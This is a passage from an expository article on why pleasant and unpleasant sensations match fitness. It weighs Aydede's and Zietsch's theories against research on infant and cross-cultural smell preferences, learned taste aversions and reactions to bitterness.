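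Like functionalism, the theory seems to get the order of explanation wrong. It implies that a banana's taste is pleasant because people want it, when they seem to want it because it is pleasant. Aydede adds that the theory requires more thought than babies and animals are capable of. A rat can want cheese, but to want its own sensation of tasting cheese, it would have to think about its sensations. The desire would also be odd, because it would be satisfied as soon as it existed.

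Replacing "wanting" with "liking" doesn't help the theory much. If liking a sensation involves thinking about it, babies and rats are still a problem. If it doesn't, "liking" may just be a name for whatever makes the sensation pleasant, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

Aydede's own proposal combines the two approaches. He thinks pleasantness is a way the brain processes a sensation. This processing inclines the animal to seek more of the same, prepares it to act and influences what it learns, and the animal feels this as pleasantness. He compares sensations to dances and pleasantness to speed. People can dance both a waltz and a tango fast, and we can see what the two have in common, but nobody can perform the speed without a dance.

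On the attitude theory, for the taste of sugar to be pleasant is just for the animal to want it. Selection can favour animals that want it, so selection explains the match between feeling and fitness fairly easily. But if the wanting is itself a feeling, one can ask why that feeling goes with eating, as Cutter and Crummett ask about felt dislike. On the tone theory, the same question arises about the tone. Aydede answers it by identifying the tone with the processing, so he faces the same objections as the functionalists.

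The estimated one-in-nine chance that the match arose by luck also depends on pleasures having something in common. If the pleasures of sugar, warmth and rest are unrelated feelings, no single law could cover them all, and a lucky match would be much less likely.

The comparison with dancing fits the mouse results well, since a waltz danced slowly is still a waltz. Aydede suggests that sweet tastes may be like dances that people normally perform fast, because we are wired from birth to enjoy them. If so, selection could have made sugar more or less pleasant to our ancestors without changing its sweetness.

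## Whether liking and disgust are learned

Mice and newborn babies accept sweet liquids and reject bitter ones with little or no chance to learn, but that doesn't show when the tastes begin to feel good or bad. Zietsch thinks that every sensation starts out neutral, and that each person learns early in life to find some pleasant and others unpleasant. If so, natural selection only had to produce animals that learn, and never had to match feelings to fitness.

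### How a neutral sensation could become unpleasant

Zietsch starts from ordinary associative learning. If a rat gets an electric shock whenever a red light comes on, it soon avoids the light even without the shock. Psychologists call the shock an unconditioned stimulus, because the rat avoids it without training, and the light a conditioned stimulus. People's likes change in the same way, so they come to like a neutral thing less if it keeps appearing alongside something bad.

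His new idea is that a sensation can act as the red light. His main example is pain, but the steps for the smell of rot would be these.

1. Natural selection fixes which things an animal treats as threats or rewards without training. Even a honeybee avoids some things by instinct and learns to avoid whatever goes with them.
2. When the brain detects a threat and deals with it, some of that activity comes with a sensation. At first the sensation is neither good nor bad and doesn't move the animal to do anything. Different people might even have different sensations in the same situation.
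3. The sensation and the threat keep occurring together, so the brain comes to interpret the sensation as bad, meaning something to avoid. This interpreting is not conscious.
4. The person now avoids the sensation and finds it unpleasant. For Zietsch, interpreting one's own sensation as bad is what finding it unpleasant means.

He compares this to recognising a face. A friend's face and a stranger's may produce equally detailed visual sensations, but recognition changes the whole experience.

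This would explain why feelings match fitness. Any sensation that regularly came with harm would have become unpleasant, so Zietsch doesn't need to assume thirteen lucky pairings or thirteen laws of nature. Someone to whom sugar tasted the way salt tastes to us would have learned to enjoy that taste.

This view also explains why many sensations are neutral. Green accompanies good things about as often as bad ones, so people have no reason to interpret it as either. Excitement and surprise accompany both, and their valence depends on the situation. The same nervousness may feel bad before an unprepared speech and good before a date. Zietsch thinks the phenomenal powers view has more trouble explaining such sensations. He even suggests that children learn to hear notes as running from low to high, partly by controlling the pitch of their own voices.

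Zietsch calls his explanation non-adaptive, but selection still plays a large part in it by determining what counts as a threat. Learning then explains why the smell that goes with the threat is foul, but neither selection nor learning explains why the smell is eggy.

The proposal conflicts with epiphenomenalism. If sensations are not physical, the animal learns to link a non-physical sensation with a harm and changes its behavior as a result, so the sensation affects the body, at least indirectly. An epiphenomenalist could answer that the brain links the harm to the brain activity behind the sensation, and no learning experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. But the epiphenomenalist would then need a law of nature to make the sensation feel bad once the brain had learned the link, which brings back the original puzzle.

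### What young children make of foul smells

Zietsch reports no experiments of his own. The most relevant evidence comes from research on smell, where psychologists have long disagreed about whether likes and dislikes are inborn.

In 1958 Stein, Ottenberg and Roulet reported that most three- and four-year-olds called the smells of synthetic sweat and faeces pleasant, while older children mostly disliked them. Rozin, Hammer and colleagues (1986), in *The child's conception of food*, offered 54 children aged 16 months to five years more than 30 things to eat, including paper, a leaf, washing-up liquid, a grasshopper and human hair. Of the youngest children, 62 per cent ate imitation dog faeces made of peanut butter and strong cheese, but only 8 per cent ate the hair.

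These results show that toddlers lack much of adult disgust, but they are weaker evidence about smell. Peanut butter and cheese are foods, so a toddler who doesn't know what dog faeces look like has little reason to refuse an imitation made from them. Young children also tend to answer yes to an adult's question, so if they were asked whether they liked a smell, their answers would make any smell seem pleasant.

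In 1988 Hilary Schmidt and Gary Beauchamp avoided that problem with a game. Three-year-olds assigned smells they liked to Big Bird, a friendly character from the television programme *Sesame Street*, and smells they disliked to Oscar the Grouch, who lives in a dustbin. The children's choices were much like those of adults, though not for every smell.

Critics have questioned the method, including the psychologist Trygg Engen, who thought that people learn all their likes and dislikes for smells. His 1997 paper with a co-author, *Relationship between development of odor perception and language*, reviewed what small children say and found no evidence that they express preferences for smells. But a child who hasn't yet learned to describe smells may still dislike some of them.

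Some dislikes clearly develop late. In *Age-related Changes in Children's Hedonic Response to Male Body Odor*, Stevenson and Repacholi had children with an average age of about nine and adolescents of about 17 smell male sweat. Only the adolescent girls disliked it, and only they could identify it. This finding may not apply to the smell of rot, because people could learn to dislike the smell of men's bodies for social reasons unrelated to spoiled food.

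### Babies in their first days and months

Three-year-olds have had plenty of time to learn, so researchers have also tested babies. *Olfactory Perception in Infants* (Schmidt, 1990) describes giving nine-month-olds three rattles that looked the same, one with a pleasant smell, one with an unpleasant smell and one with no smell. Adults who watched videos of the babies without knowing which rattle was which judged the smell from the babies' behaviour more accurately than chance. Babies put scented rattles in their mouths more often than unscented ones whether or not adults liked the smell, so a toddler who mouths something foul may not be enjoying the smell.

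French researchers followed infants from 8 to 22 months and timed how long they mouthed scented and unscented bottles. At every age the infants spent less time mouthing bottles with smells that adults dislike than bottles with smells that adults like. At 12 months they avoided trimethylamine, which smells of old fish, and dimethyl disulphide, a sulphur compound that rotting meat gives off. At 22 months they still avoided dimethyl disulphide. They never mouthed the fruit-scented bottles clearly longer than the unscented ones. However, the researchers always presented the unpleasant smell last, so the infants may have mouthed those bottles less because they were getting bored.

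Jacob Steiner, who photographed newborns' reactions to tastes, also tested their reactions to strong smells in the first hours of life. Rotten egg and shrimp produced faces that adults read as disgust. Banana and vanilla produced faces that looked like enjoyment, but less reliably, and about a fifth of the babies seemed to reject banana. In 1997 Robert Soussignan, Benoist Schaal and colleagues tested three-day-olds with much weaker smells. Butyric acid, which smells of rancid butter, drew more negative faces, while vanillin drew negative and positive ones about equally often.

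*Unconditional response to offensive smells* compares newborns with adults, using strong solutions of two compounds.

| Compound | Newborns who reacted negatively | Adults who reacted negatively |
|---|---|---|
| Butyric acid | 62.5% | 100% |
| Androstenone | 74% | 42.3% |

Newborns have already been exposed to both compounds, since amniotic fluid contains androstenone and breast milk contains both. If feeding and comfort could make any smell pleasant, they should have made these two pleasant. The paper concludes that some smells are offensive regardless of experience. This conclusion is too strong, because the solutions were far more concentrated than anything in milk, and a smell that is mild and familiar at one strength may be repellent at another. The fall for androstenone may also have little to do with learning, because many adults can't smell it.

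Newborns' reactions to butyric acid and rotten egg are still hard to explain by learning, since newborns have never eaten spoiled food. These reactions suggest that people are born with a few rough aversions, while liking a smell depends more on experience.

### Tastes that people acquire

Babies begin learning about flavours before birth, through the amniotic fluid. Those whose mothers ate garlic, anise or carrot late in pregnancy respond favourably to those smells after birth, for hours in some studies and months in others. In 2000 Schaal and colleagues found that newborns whose mothers had regularly eaten anise turned towards its smell, while other newborns ignored or disliked it.

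Babies continue this learning as they feed. When mothers put camomile on the breast at each feed from birth, their babies preferred its smell within three or four days and still did about two years later. Beauchamp and Mennella (2011) argue in *Flavor Perception in Human Infants* that flavours in breast milk, formula and early foods have a lasting effect on what people like.

Infant formula is a useful test of whether liking is learned because brands differ so much in flavour. Hydrolysate formula, whose proteins are already broken into smaller pieces, smells and tastes unpleasant to most adults. *Flavor experiences during formula feeding are related to preferences during childhood* (2002) compared four- and five-year-olds who had drunk milk, soy or hydrolysate formula as infants. Years after they had stopped drinking hydrolysate, the children raised on it were more likely to like its smell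 and flavour than those raised on milk formula.

Adults can also learn to like or dislike a smell. Herz, Beland and Hellerstein (2004), in *Changing Odor Hedonic Perception Through Emotional Associations in Humans*, commissioned a new, mildly unpleasant smell. Fifteen women smelled it in the air while they won money at a computer game, and again the next day while they watched funny film scenes. Fifteen others had the game and film without the smell, the smell without the enjoyable activities, or neither. The first group came to rate the smell as more pleasant, while the other women's ratings hardly changed. In a second experiment, people liked a pleasant new smell somewhat less after smelling it during a frustrating game.

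The smell of wintergreen shows a similar effect outside the laboratory. Herz and colleagues report that it got one of the lowest pleasantness ratings in a British study from the 1960s and the highest in an American study about a decade later. The British participants were likely to remember it from wartime pain-relief ointments, while Americans knew it from sweets.

People also learn to love food that smells of decay. Outsiders often find durian, Chinese century eggs, ripe French cheese and Swedish fermented herring close to inedible. The archaeologist John Speth has collected many accounts by travellers and ethnographers of northern peoples who enjoyed eating meat and fish that had rotted for weeks or months. In 2022 he and Eugène Morin reported similar accounts from the tropics. Speth concludes that disgust at putrid meat is learned. He also thinks the practice was useful because microbes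 soften and partly digest the meat, which saves fuel and chewing.

The accounts come mostly from outsiders who may have exaggerated what shocked them, but there are too many to dismiss. They show that disgust at putrid meat isn't fixed for life, but people may still be born with a dislike of it, because learning can overcome inborn dislikes. Newborns gape at bitter drops, for example, yet many grow up to enjoy coffee and beer. A learned liking may also apply only to a particular food. Someone who loves ripe cheese may find much the same smell repellent on an unwashed body.

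### The same smells in nine societies

If people learned which smells they like mainly from their culture, different societies should disagree about smells. Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues tested 225 people from nine societies, including hunter-gatherers in Thailand and Malaysia, farmers in Ecuador and city dwellers in Mexico (*The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, 2022). Each person sniffed ten pens, each containing a single kind of molecule, and ranked them from most to least pleasant.

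Which molecule it was accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in rankings, and the society a person came from for 6 per cent. The remaining 54 per cent reflected differences between individuals in the same society. That last figure includes errors as well as real differences in taste. (The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

The researchers checked that their method could have detected a strong cultural effect. When they scrambled the rankings differently for each society, culture accounted for 41 per cent. When they assigned people to societies at random, it still accounted for 2 per cent, so the effect measured in the real data was only about four points above chance. They also built a computer model from New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules. It predicted each society's average ranking better than a randomly chosen member of that society did.

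In *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024) gave less weight to the agreement across cultures. They asked 582 people in five societies to rate 15 smells. People found a smell more pleasant if they knew it, and familiarity accounted for much more of the variation in ratings than the smell or the society did.

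| | Arshamian and colleagues | Sorokowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rank ten smells | Rate 15 smells |
| Share due to the smell | 41% | 14% |
| Share due to the society | 6% | 7% |
| Share due to familiarity | Not measured | 37% |

The two figures for society measure different things. In a ranking task everyone gives out the same ten ranks, so no society can rank smells higher overall than another, and the 6 per cent measures only disagreement about which smells are better. Sorokowski's 7 per cent measures how much societies differ in liking smells in general. In his study, smell, society and the interaction between them together account for 28 per cent of the variation. Subtracting the shares for smell and for society leaves about 7 per cent for disagreement about particular smells, which is close to the 6 per cent from the ranking task.

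The studies differ more on how much the molecule matters. Arshamian's group used smells ranging from very pleasant to very unpleasant, and a wider range makes the molecule seem more important. The figure for familiarity is also hard to interpret, because people may be more likely to say they know a smell if they like it.

If people slowly absorb their likes from their culture, culture should matter more with age. Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026), in *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, tested this on 394 people aged 3 to 81 in Tanzania, Pakistan, Papua and Scotland. The four groups ranked 11 smells in much the same order, and children agreed with each other about as much as adults did. Only the three- and four-year-olds seemed a little less consistent than some older children. Fish came last everywhere, but on a scale from 0 to 100 its average rating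 was 14 among the Pakistanis and 49 among the Hadza of Tanzania.

Kowal and colleagues expected the most agreement about unpleasant smells, since the danger of infection is the same everywhere, but they found more agreement about pleasant ones. However, the worst smells in the study were fish, garlic and butter, which are all foods, so it doesn't test reactions to rot or faeces. The US military looked for a smell that would repel everyone, for use in a stink bomb, but found none that every ethnic group disliked. A smell could fail that test and still disgust almost everyone.

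Agreement between societies doesn't show that likes are inborn. People could learn the same likes in each society, since fruit is good to eat and faeces carry disease everywhere. Arshamian and colleagues accept that their results don't decide the question, but in a statement from Karolinska Institutet (2022) Arshamian went further, saying that molecular structure explains why we like or dislike a smell.

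Mandairon, Poncelet and colleagues (2009), in *Humans and Mice Express Similar Olfactory Preferences*, found that laboratory mice spent longer sniffing smells that people rated as more pleasant. Mice that have lived on dry pellets can't have learned this preference from fruit and rotten meat. The match is only a tendency, though. For example, mice are attracted to trimethylamine, which people dislike.

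### Sickness, taste and light

People and animals learn some associations much more easily than others. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water, with a flash of light and a click at each lick. They made some rats ill with X-rays or a toxic salt, and gave others electric shocks. Later they tested the flavour separately from the light and click.

| What the rats had experienced | Flavoured water | Plain water with light and click |
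|---|---|---|
| Illness | Drank less | Kept drinking |
| Shock | Kept drinking | Drank less |

The rats had met the flavour, the light and the click together, but they connected illness with the flavour and shock with the light and click, so their learning depended on more than things happening together. Connecting illness with flavour makes sense for an animal whose illnesses usually come from food. Garcia's group also found that rats would avoid a flavour even when the illness came more than an hour later, whereas most learning about shocks requires the shock to follow within seconds.

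Adult rats might have learned earlier in life that stomach trouble follows food. But in 1982 Gary Gemberling and Michael Domjan found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, which connected illness with taste and shock with the texture of the floor. What an animal connects with illness also depends on its species. In a 1971 experiment by Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues, quail, which find their food by sight, learned to avoid water of a certain colour after becoming ill, but rats did not.

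People's learned aversions to food can be irrational. In 1978 Ilene Bernstein reported that children who ate an unusual flavour of ice cream before chemotherapy were much less likely to choose it afterwards, although many of them knew that the drugs had made them sick.

These results fit Zietsch's account but imply a larger role for selection. In his account, selection determines what counts as a threat. It must also influence which sensations an animal can learn to dislike in response to each threat. A person with food poisoning usually comes to dislike the food, not the plate or the people they ate with. Human disgust may therefore depend on learning and still be largely a product of evolution, because inherited biases shape the learning.

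### Whether inborn rejection of bitterness refutes the proposal

Newborns make faces at bitter drops, and mice that had never tasted anything bitter licked less when light activated the part of their cortex that responds to bitter tastes. This looks like direct evidence against the theory that people learn to find bitterness unpleasant.

Zietsch can reply that a newborn's gape at a bitter taste shows only inborn behaviour. On his theory, selection fixes some reactions, and animals may reject bitter compounds without training. A baby would gape by reflex the first time, while the bitterness itself felt neutral, and would begin to find the taste unpleasant after rejecting it a few times. Newborns cannot report whether the first taste was already unpleasant.

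The reply is consistent, but it weakens the case for learning. Zietsch says that animals learn to avoid a sensation. If bitterness accompanies activity in the bitter cortex, the mice avoided it before they had any chance to learn. He would have to say that inborn wiring, and not the sensation, made them stop licking. The only remaining role for learning would be to make the sensation unpleasant, and no experiment on mice can observe that.

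In a simpler version of the theory, natural selection would build in some of the interpretations. A brain that can learn to treat a sensation as bad could presumably also develop to treat bitterness as bad from the start. Zietsch's explanation of the match would still hold, because it depends on the brain interpreting sensations according to what goes with them, whether it learns or inherits the interpretation. The evidence suggests that reactions to bitterness are mostly inherited, reactions to the smell of sweat are mostly learned, and reactions to the smell of rot are a mixture.

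People who have a sensation for the first time as adults could provide a better test. Zietsch's original version implies that a first pain, or a first bitter taste, should be neutral, whereas Mørch expects it to be unpleasant at once. Researchers could ask someone like the woman who first felt pain after taking naloxone, but they would need to do so before the person had learned anything from the sensation, and a single pairing can sometimes teach an association.

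### Whether "interpreted as bad" explains unpleasantness

Some people avoid a food without disliking its taste. In 1982 Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin asked people about foods that had made them ill. Those who had felt nausea usually came to dislike the taste. Those who had had a rash or trouble breathing tended to avoid the food as dangerous but still liked its taste. In 1983 Pelchat, Harvey Grill and colleagues found a similar difference in rats, which gaped at a taste that had come before nausea, as they do at quinine. Rats also drank less of a taste that had come before a shock, but they did not gape at it.

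So learning that something is bad doesn't always make it unpleasant. Zietsch can account for this because he distinguishes a thing from the sensation of it. People regard the virus that causes COVID-19 as bad without feeling anything unpleasant, because they interpret the virus itself as bad. Similarly, someone with a peanut allergy may interpret peanuts as bad but not their taste. But Zietsch still has to explain why nausea turns people against the taste while a rash turns them only against the food, when both accompany the same taste and signal harm. An inherited bias in learning may explain this, but he doesn't mention one.

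The larger difficulty is explaining why interpreting a sensation as bad should feel bad. The interpretation is unconscious and, by Zietsch's account, not unpleasant in itself. Hedonic inversion seems as easy to imagine as before, since a brain could classify a smell as something to avoid and the smell could still be delightful. If the link between the interpretation and the feeling is a further fact about the world, Zietsch, like everyone else, needs a law or an identity to connect them.

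His definition suggests that he could instead say there is no further fact, because being unpleasant just is being interpreted as bad. But he rejects both Robinson's account of pleasure and analytic functionalism for making the match true by definition, and his own definition of unpleasantness is open to much the same objection. It makes him a functionalist about valence but not about sensory identity, since he thinks the underlying sensation has a character that no interpretation gives it.
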